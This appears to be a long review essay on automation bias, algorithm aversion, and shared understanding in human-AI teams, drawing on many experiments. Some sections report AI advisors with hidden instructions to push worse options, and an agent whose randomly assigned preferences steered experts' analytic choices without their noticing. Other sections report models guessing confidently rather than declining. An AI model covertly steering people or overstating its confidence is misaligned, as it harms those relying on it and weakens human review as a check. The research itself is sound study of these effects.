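Calibrated trust has to match the machine's reliability case by case, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that. Suppose the 80 percent machine is right on 95 percent of routine questions and 65 percent of unusual ones, with equal numbers of each, and the person is right on 70 percent of both. When they disagree, the machine is right 89 percent of the time on routine questions but only 44 percent of the time on unusual ones. Someone who knows only the average will follow the machine on both kinds and get 80 percent right, while someone who can recognise unusual questions and keeps their own answer on those will get 82.5 percent right.

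Someone who relies on a machine's average accuracy trusts it too much on unusual questions and too little on routine ones, even if their estimate of that average is exactly right. Fok and Weld compare knowing when to rely on a machine to a photographer's knowledge of automatic exposure. It usually works but can fail in a snowy landscape, so experienced photographers override it there. People can also use the advice itself to judge whether to trust it. If a machine rarely raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a problem, it makes sense to accept its alarms and look more closely when it reports nothing.

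People also need to know how reliable their own judgement is. Ma and colleagues note that self-confidence is often a poor guide, so they tried to estimate people's accuracy from their behaviour. Their participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers modelled each participant's decision rules, let the participant correct them, and tested the rules on similar past cases. In an experiment with 293 people, participants' trust in the AI was more appropriate when the system used both this estimate and the AI's confidence than when it used the AI's confidence alone. The improvement was clearest when the AI was wrong.

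Even the difficulty of a question is a misleading clue to whether a current language model will answer it correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. If each question in a set were asked four times, the same models would get all 16 answers right an average of 85.8 percent of the time.

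Some of that drop follows from the scoring, since one miss in 16 fails the set. But scoring whole sets also magnifies differences that look small in single-try accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2 against 97.8 percent) and 29.4 points behind on whole sets (63.0 against 92.4 percent). Refusals to answer account for about four points of the larger gap.

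The failures were also hard to predict from similar questions. Among the 12 best models, in 61 to 85 percent of the sets with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. A user who tests a model on a similar question and gets a good answer could easily trust it too much. These failure rates are higher than users would normally see, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development.

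Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models do badly on different kinds of questions. People did worst on mathematical and language-based reasoning questions and best on visual ones, while the models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate in vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People who assume that a model is most accurate on the questions they find easy will therefore tend to check the wrong answers. But these differences also make combining human and model judgment more useful, provided the person knows which questions each tends to get wrong.

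An accuracy figure also leaves out how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses wrongly 24 times and the second twice, and they decline to answer the rest. The first gives 84 answers, of which 71 percent are right, and the second gives 62, of which 97 percent are right. Both have an accuracy of 60 percent, but an answer from the second deserves much more trust. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, models declined to give a definite answer in only 4 percent of their wrong responses.

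Users also cannot count on a model to express doubt when it is wrong. Kelly and colleagues had an AI label the wrong responses, and it found hedging in 39 percent of those from Anthropic's models, 14 percent from Google's and 7 percent from OpenAI's. They did not label correct responses, so it is unclear whether any of these models hedge more when they are wrong than when they are right.

### The cost of checking

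Looking for evidence takes time and attention, and much of what researchers call bias may be a reasonable way of saving both. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, raised this objection in the early 2000s. An operator with many instruments should look at each one only as often as its importance and failure rate justify. An operator who does this perfectly will still miss some faults. Researchers therefore can't treat a missed fault as proof of complacency until they have worked out how often a good operator would have looked at that instrument.

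Suppose a manager receives sales analyses from an AI agent. A bad analysis costs the company $10,000, and a careful check costs $150 of the manager's time and catches three in four errors. Checking is then worth the cost only if more than one analysis in 50 is wrong. If the agent gets one in 100 wrong, the manager should accept its analyses unchecked, and will sooner or later act on a bad one. This might count as automation bias under Mosier's 2009 definition, which concerns the decision process, even though the manager calculated correctly.

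People do seem to weigh stakes and effort in roughly this way. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI when a correct answer mattered more to them, for example with an email to the boss rather than the tone of a tweet. The effort of checking matters too. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that predicts whether a maze has a way out. If it only answers yes, a person has to solve the maze to verify the answer. If it also draws the path, the person can quickly check the answer by following the line.

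The objection is right about single errors, and it explains some of the laboratory evidence. The students in Skitka's flight simulation faced no penalty for pressing the wrong button, so even looking at a gauge may not have seemed worth the effort. The objection is much less convincing for the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alarm, because they had checked less than they themselves later said the decision required.

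Relying on a machine to save effort can also be rational for the person deciding but excessive for the others it affects. The manager saves the three hours a check takes, but the company bears the $10,000 loss. When a doctor skips a check, the patient bears the risk.

Finally, the calculation depends on the machine's failure rate, which people learn largely by checking. A manager who stops reading the analyses will not notice if an update makes the agent worse, or if a new product line gives it data it handles badly. Some checks are worth making for this information alone, even when the chance of catching an error is too small to justify them. So the economy argument supports checking less as a machine proves reliable, but rarely supports stopping altogether when the machine or its work keeps changing.

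### Rejecting good advice

The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, can be just as harmful. It is a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in a 2015 paper. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on its forecasts, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

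An AI could lose people's trust by correctly disagreeing with them when they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes how people's trust depends heavily on whether the AI agrees with them in such cases. In the paper's simplified model, people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to its rate of agreement with them on the confident cases. If someone is right on 90 percent of the cases they feel sure about, a perfect AI would contradict them on the other 10 percent. They would then ignore it in 10 percent of the cases where they are unsure and it could help. If the AI instead copied their confident mistakes, they would always follow it when unsure.

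In the study by Berger and colleagues, people failed to adopt correct advice in about 14 out of 100 cases and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in about 3, which suggests that rejecting good advice is common. This may not apply in other settings, because people in such studies have often committed to an answer before they see the machine's, and may want to defend it. A radiologist who sees the software's mark straight away has no earlier answer to defend. The balance between rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice also varies between tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who got advice without explanations overrode it in only 40 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

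*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Performance tended to fall below that level when the AI was the better one and rise above it when the person was. The type of task also mattered. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) summarizes the pattern as losses in judgment and decisions and gains in creating content.

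Guo and colleagues point out that when a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person appears to rely on it too little, yet researchers who count outcomes often find that most of the loss comes from accepting its wrong advice. These can both be true. In the worked example, someone who always follows the machine makes 20 mistakes, all from accepting wrong advice. But without clues about which advice to reject, following it less would lead to more mistakes.

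The problem persists in later work, but it is better understood. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, where the AI was right 77 percent of the time, its advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The advice helped overall because it was usually right. As machines improve, their advice does harm less often, and people lose more by ignoring it.

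In an extreme example from medicine, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83 percent correctly, and physicians who could look things up diagnosed 36 percent correctly. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

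If the figures for the hard cases held for one physician and the system on the same set, the system would be right in at least 79 percent of the cases where exactly one of them was right, however much their errors overlapped. A generalist who routinely overruled it would then be making a serious mistake. The comparison does not establish whether the same is true of specialists. According to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24, TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. The physicians also worked without the system's advice, so the comparison does not show how many would have taken it.

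## How often people defer to present-day AI, and why

Automation bias persists with current AI tools, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide. The report cites evidence of the bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and describes a similar pattern in everyday use. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own views.

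Bengio and colleagues give no overall rate, and note that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In later experiments, wrong advice overturned pathologists' correct estimates about 7 percent of the time, while data analysts chose the option their AI agent favoured 86 percent of the time. The difference doesn't show that the analysts were more gullible, because they had no wrong advice to reject.

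### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who can get an answer from an AI seldom admit that they don't know, even when the AI is wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some participants, chosen at random, also had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model tended to make something up and was almost always wrong.

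In three of the five studies, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The percentages below are averages over the six questions.

| Study | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people), unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310), unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
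| 2 (812), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the first three studies listed, and in study 3, people had to ask for the AI's answer. In study 4 it appeared on the screen automatically, and they declined about as rarely. Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

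Among unpaid participants, the number of correct answers dropped by about two-thirds. It would not have dropped if people had used the AI's answers only where they would otherwise have declined to answer, so some must have used them in place of answers they knew or could have worked out.

The mistake also cost paid participants money. According to the figures for study 3, those with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

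Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but nobody had told the participants that. When the researchers tried three stronger models, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect a correct answer. In study 2, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, and at that level answering is a better bet than declining. Their mistake was to believe the AI, which led them to answer.

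The researchers have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. They also used only small payments and questions about films, and did not record whether people checked the answers elsewhere.

Advice can also move people towards options with visible faults. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Participants rated four ways of handling a decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI advisor. The researchers designed one option to be best and gave the others recognisable flaws, such as a subscription that locks the buyer in. Some advisors had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, which multiplied the odds that people preferred a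 worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 percent of participants still called these advisors helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral advisor.

### Pathologists and a second estimate

Specialists sometimes give up correct judgments too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

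The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7 percent. An earlier review had found rates of 6 to 11 percent in other medical fields. Such a rate by itself is weak evidence of how careful the experts were, since they can only make this mistake when they start out right and the AI is wrong. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found that wrong advice from a medical system raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26 percent.

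With numerical estimates, researchers can also measure how far people move. The *weight of advice* is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance they could have moved:

ω = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the way they move from their first estimate towards it. If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. In a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI, the average weight was 0.54. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate did.

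They interpret this as anchoring, but it could also be good practice. When two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, the best policy is to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. The 7 percent may also include some changes that the AI did not cause. The experts always worked alone first, and no group repeated the task without AI, so nobody knows how many correct estimates would have become wrong on a second look even without it.

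### West Point cadets and the public

Future officers seem to handle an algorithm's advice better than other people their age. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants tried to identify a target in an imagined military scenario, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

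The public sample came from a survey experiment that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. It covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues gave the cadets the same experiment in May 2025.

West Point cadets showed less automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This favoured the prediction that officers' training might make them careful, since West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and they can expect to use such systems in combat. The opposite prediction was that officers might rely on machines because they have to decide fast and know their own limits.

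Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. West Point selects its students, so the cadets were not randomly assigned to training. The cadets may also have found a military task more familiar, and the comparison group came from nine countries with different attitudes to the military and to AI. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6 percent completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The survey took 12 minutes, and the cadets answered it without a commander waiting for their decision.

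### An agent with a randomly assigned preference

In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a trial in which the AI's advice was neither right nor wrong. People usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what.

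Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

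The analysts had to make four choices on the way, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield relative to operating costs
- compare the farms' output levels after adjusting for other differences, or compare how their output changed over time
- estimate the effect for all members, or only for the farms that had enrolled
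- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

For each analyst, coin flips determined which option the agent would favour on each of these choices and on the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

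Analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time on the four analytical choices. Analysts who ignored the agent would still have matched it about 50 percent of the time, because its preference was set by a coin flip. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, its preference decided about 72 percent of the choices, and the analysts made the other 28 percent for their own reasons, matching the agent on half of those by chance.

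When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time. The agent spoke first on 77 percent of the choices. On 39 percent of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation to extend or end the service. Its assigned preference shifted the recommendation by an estimated 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the preferences assigned for the four earlier choices predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it, even if the analyst makes the last decision alone.

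Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52 percent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The others may still have known that it influenced them, since someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as a reason without saying who made it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

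The 86 percent figure probably overstates how much influence an agent has in ordinary use, because the researchers had told this one to favor particular options. But ordinary agents also favor some options over others. Without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

The study had other limits. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. The study used only one task, with artificial data. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

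IT之家 reports that 6 percent of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55 percent of those done without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the comparison group was probably tiny. *Everything but the Software* (2026) notes that 50 of the 61 analysts Anthropic recruited used the agent. If the other 11 were the comparison group, 55 percent is six people.

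### Deference when both options are defensible

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on over-reliance normally assumes there is a right answer. By that standard, most of the analysts' deference was not over-reliance, because the evidence available to them supported both options.

The analysts may have behaved sensibly. If two methods are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by accepting the agent's suggestion and saves some time. They did not know that a coin flip had produced the suggestion, so for all they knew, the agent had noticed something in the data that they had missed.

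This defence works better for one choice than for all four. Together, the choices did much to determine whether the farms kept their advisory service, so the recommendation the cooperative received depended heavily on arbitrary decisions. An analyst working alone would also have made somewhat arbitrary choices, and a different analyst might have reached the opposite conclusion. But an analyst working alone could have told the board which alternatives they had considered and why they preferred one. An analyst who never considered the alternatives cannot do this, and the board may not realise that nobody considered them.

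On 39 percent of choices, analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. These choices therefore look like automation bias in Mosier's 2009 sense, which does not require an error. Cases in which analysts switched sides are harder to judge. Suppose an analyst picks yield per hectare because the cooperative is short of land, then drops it as soon as the agent recommends yield relative to costs. That is over-reliance, because the analyst ignored a specific reason for the original choice. If the agent instead pointed out that the service had also raised the farms' costs, switching could be reasonable.

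A further experiment could help separate these cases. After an analyst has switched, a second agent could make the best argument for the original option. Analysts who switch back are probably following whoever spoke last. KIberblick compares the agent to the first person to speak in a meeting, whose proposal tends to anchor the discussion, but the trial did not test whether an agent has more influence than such a colleague. Researchers could test this by having a human colleague argue for the randomly chosen option.

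This deference weakens human approval as a safeguard. Reviewers who look only for errors will not find a problem, because each choice is defensible. *Everything but the Software* makes a related point about programming, that a record of someone approving a decision does not show that they weighed the alternatives independently.

Professionals do not always defer to AI on judgment calls. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts reports on security alerts for analysts who decide whether the alerts are real threats. Analysts could use the companion's work without adopting its judgment. Those who deleted its recommendation still kept a median of 94.2 percent of its draft, compared with 97.2 percent for those who accepted the recommendation. When the companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, analysts closed 26 of them as harmless and left only 12 as uncertain. These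 analysts handle alerts for a living, while the analysts in Anthropic's trial were new to farming. The companion also left the decision open in those 40 cases, which may have prompted analysts to make it themselves.

### Belief that the machine knows better

The best evidence about why people rely on AI comes from experiments in which researchers randomly vary a possible cause and measure whether reliance changes. If they only measure the possible cause without varying it, something else may explain its link to reliance.

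Bengio and colleagues list belief in a system's superiority as one reason people follow wrong advice. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. However, the experiment did not randomly assign those attitudes, so this finding is a correlation. Anthropic's trial did not reproduce it; IT之家 reports that analysts who trusted AI less were not reliably less influenced by the agent.

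Changing the label on the advice is a more direct test. In the cooperation game that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, advice had a significant effect only when it carried the AI label. The label may have made people think the advice was better, but they could also have been curious about the AI or felt less responsible for the outcome.

### Saved effort and fluent wording

The evidence that people defer to save effort is stronger. In the annotation experiment, people were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy. In study 3, paid participants asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and got more answers right. Since everyone saw the same advice, the improvement must have come from how people used it.

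The payments were small, and much of the deference remained. Larger stakes might reduce it further. But some people may have believed the AI completely and seen no reason to make an effort, whatever the payment.

Correlational evidence is consistent with this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people agreed with an AI's advice 50 percent of the time when they reported using the evidence provided, and 64 percent when they did not. Using the evidence may have made them more critical, or they may have used it mainly when they already doubted the advice.

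Fluent wording is a plausible cause of deference, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough. But people with access to the AI differed from the others in several ways at once: they had an answer, it was well written, and it came from a machine. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to show everyone the same wrong answer, in polished sentences for some and as a single word or a clumsy note for others. The analysts who repeated the agent's arguments almost word for word may have liked the phrasing or found the arguments good.

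### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by limiting the time pathologists had for half of the images. Under the limit, the pathologists did not abandon correct estimates for wrong AI advice more often. But they gave the AI's estimate more weight, and when they did go wrong, their final estimates were further from the truth.

Other experiments have found conflicting effects of time pressure on reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and one from 2022 in which they relied on it less. Marcoccia and colleagues describe recent work in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and time pressure did not remove this pattern.

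Stress can lead people to reject correct information from a machine. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. They also think early reports about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, were probably wrong to suggest that operators had only seconds to decide.

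### Low confidence in oneself

The pathologists who were more confident when they worked alone depended less on the AI, which makes sense because people who doubt their own judgment have a good reason to take advice. But pathologists who were more confident while using the AI depended on it more. Rosbach and colleagues measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so both findings are correlations.

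These findings are easier to reconcile if confidence can be a result of deference as well as a cause. The film experiments support this, because participants were given access to AI at random and those who had it were much more confident. Someone may start out unsure, adopt the AI's answer and end up sure of it. If so, confidence after a decision is a poor sign that the person judged independently. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts who always followed the agent were just as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

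### Limited expertise

The evidence about expertise is mixed, and all of it is correlational because researchers cannot assign years of experience at random. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they worked on a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked what the agent did, but they finished less.

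In Anthropic's trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected analysts from the agent's influence. This may be because expertise helps people mainly by letting them recognise mistakes, and the agent's assigned preferences contained none. The trial had only 50 analysts, so it could also have missed a moderate effect of experience.

Even on tasks with a right answer, expertise does not always protect people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers with the software. Perhaps it could hurt their performance most because they could find cancers that it missed, but six readers are too few to be sure.

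Experience may also make influence harder to notice. The Transmitter cites another study in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the agents, who had an average of seven to nine years of experience, as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

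## What it means for a team to understand a problem in common

An expert who doesn't notice a machine's influence cannot warn colleagues about it. The colleagues may still catch a mistake, but this is easier if they are all working on the same question, know who was supposed to check the machine's answer and know where the machine tends to fail. *Shared understanding* is the degree to which team members agree, and are right, about the problem, each other's roles and the machine's limits.

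Researchers usually call a team's common understanding of a problem a "shared mental model". Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse set out the idea in 1993 as a way to study team training. It grew out of watching expert teams, which "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate" (quoted in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*). According to the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), they can do this because people who see their task and roles in a similar way can predict what their teammates will need and do. For example, if two pilots both know that a fire alarm can be false, one can start reading out the engine temperature before the other asks.

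### The problem, the roles and the machine

Suppose Ana, who runs a company's finances, and Ben, who manages a region, must decide whether to close a shop. An AI agent has analysed the sales figures and recommends closing it. To understand the problem in common, Ana and Ben need to agree on what they are trying to achieve, such as cutting costs this year or keeping customers for the next five. They also need to know which of them is checking the agent's data, and what the agent cannot take into account, such as the roadworks that have blocked the shop's entrance since spring.

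A team can do well on one of these and badly on another. Two radiologists may agree on what cancer looks like and on who makes the final decision, while one believes the software almost never misses a tumour and the other has seen it miss several.

The 1993 work listed four subjects that a team's mental models could cover: the equipment, the task, how members interact, and the members themselves. Later researchers merged these into knowledge of the task, including the equipment, and knowledge of the team. A team can therefore score well on task knowledge in these studies without knowing much about when its machine fails.

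### Similar pictures can be wrong

Researchers distinguish the *similarity* of members' mental models, or how closely they match one another, from their *accuracy*, or how closely they match a correct model, usually an expert's. Mental models are simplifications, and people can get by with wrong ones. The psychologist Donald Norman noticed people pressing the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than necessary. If a whole office shared that habit, its members would have similar but inaccurate models of the calculator.

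To measure both properties, researchers often ask each member how strongly pairs of factors are related. Software such as Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network and calculates how much two people's networks overlap. A simpler measure, good enough to show the principle, is the average gap between two people's ratings. Here are some invented ratings for the shop decision, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (strongly related):

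| Pair of factors | Ana | Ben | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and roadworks | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Sales and one-off bulk orders | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Roadworks and one-off bulk orders | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent's errors and sales | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent's errors and roadworks | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Agent's errors and one-off bulk orders | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Ana and Ben differ by one point on three pairs and agree on the other three, so the average gap between them is 3/6, or 0.5 points. The average gap to the expert is 11/6 (1.8 points) for Ana and 14/6 (2.3 points) for Ben. Their models are similar to each other but not very accurate.

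The large errors all concern the agent. Ana and Ben are an average of 3.5 points from the expert on the three pairs about the agent, compared with 0.7 on the three pairs about the shop. They don't realise that roadworks and bulk orders cause the agent to make errors, because its only input is a table of sales. They also agree with each other more closely about the agent (a gap of 0.3 points) than about the shop (0.7). If they took their agreement as a sign that they were right, they would be more confident in their answers about the agent, which are less accurate.

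This method depends on having an expert whose ratings are correct, which is a reasonable assumption for a tank crew's drill but harder to justify for an AI agent whose maker updates it every few months. It also depends on the list of factors. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. If they had left the roadworks off the list, Ana and Ben would have looked better informed. Asking the questions can also change the answers, since someone asked how trustworthy an AI is may become more sceptical of it.

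Researchers can avoid such questions by watching people work or recording their actions, but workload, stress and fatigue also affect behaviour. Some studies ask members whether they agree with statements such as "We understand each other". Ana and Ben could both agree strongly, and in a sense be right, but their answers would not show whether either of them understands the agent.

### What is happening now, and who knows what

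Mental models change slowly, while *situation awareness*, a concept from the engineer Mica Endsley, concerns the present moment. Its three levels are perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley measures it by stopping a simulation without warning and quizzing people about the simulated situation. A team has good situation awareness when each member has the awareness their own job requires. Two pilots may share an excellent model of how fire alarms work and still shut down a healthy engine, because the one who saw the normal temperature reading assumed the other had seen it too.

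Team members don't all need the same knowledge. A surgeon doesn't have to know everything the anaesthetist knows, but should know what to ask the anaesthetist about. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues described this in 1985 as a *transactive memory system*, in which people hold different knowledge, learn and remember who knows what, and go to the right person when they need something. When this works well, members specialise, believe what the specialists tell them, and divide tasks smoothly.

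An AI agent can be listed in that directory, and a wrong entry can do harm. If Ana thinks of the agent as the expert on the region's shops, she may never ask Ben about the roadworks. Ben may not mention them either, because he may assume the agent's data already include them.

### Solving different problems without noticing

Team members can also define the problem differently. Cronin and Weingart (2007), in *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams*, called this difference a *representational gap*. It is more likely when members come from different functions, such as engineering and marketing, and it tends to cause conflict because teammates are trying to solve essentially incompatible problems. Ana may be asking whether the shop covers its costs, while Ben is asking whether the town would lose its only branch. More sales figures won't settle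 their argument, because they disagree about which question the figures should help answer.

People often don't notice these gaps. *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity* cites the suggestion that most people define a problem automatically, without being aware of it, and that teams probably discuss solutions more than definitions. Shared words can make the gaps even harder to notice. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes people in small groups who realised after a while that they could not agree on the definitions of "risk" and "uncertainty". A team that picks up its vocabulary from an AI could likewise sound more united than it is.

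Team members may notice a gap between their understandings of a problem and still fail to close it. *Conflict across representational gaps* traces the resulting conflicts to assumptions that one side makes and the other does not. People can learn from comparing these assumptions, but more often a useful debate turns into a divisive argument. *Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* argues that these gaps also make it harder for a team to combine what its members know, so the team loses much of the benefit of having members who think differently.

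### The hidden-profile task

Even a team that agrees on the problem can fail to use what its members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with a task now called a *hidden profile*. Each member of a group receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The common facts favour a poor option, and the group can identify the best one only by pooling the rest. Groups usually fail to find it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

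Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, used a version in which three people choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. There are ten facts about each candidate, all equally important, and each member gets six of the ten. The best candidate is Gamma:

| Facts | Gamma | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all members | 1 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 0 bad |
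| Known to only one member | 6 good, 0 bad | 0 good, 6 bad |
| What any one member sees | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| All ten facts | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Every member therefore has reason to rank Gamma last. If they vote straight away, each will take the others' votes as confirmation, and the team will make a bad choice even though no one made a mistake in reasoning.

Discussion doesn't easily correct this, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of three members independently has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them comes up 40 percent of the time, while a fact known to all three comes up 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). People also tend to trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it, and to bargain over their initial preferences instead of comparing evidence.

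### Adding an AI to the team

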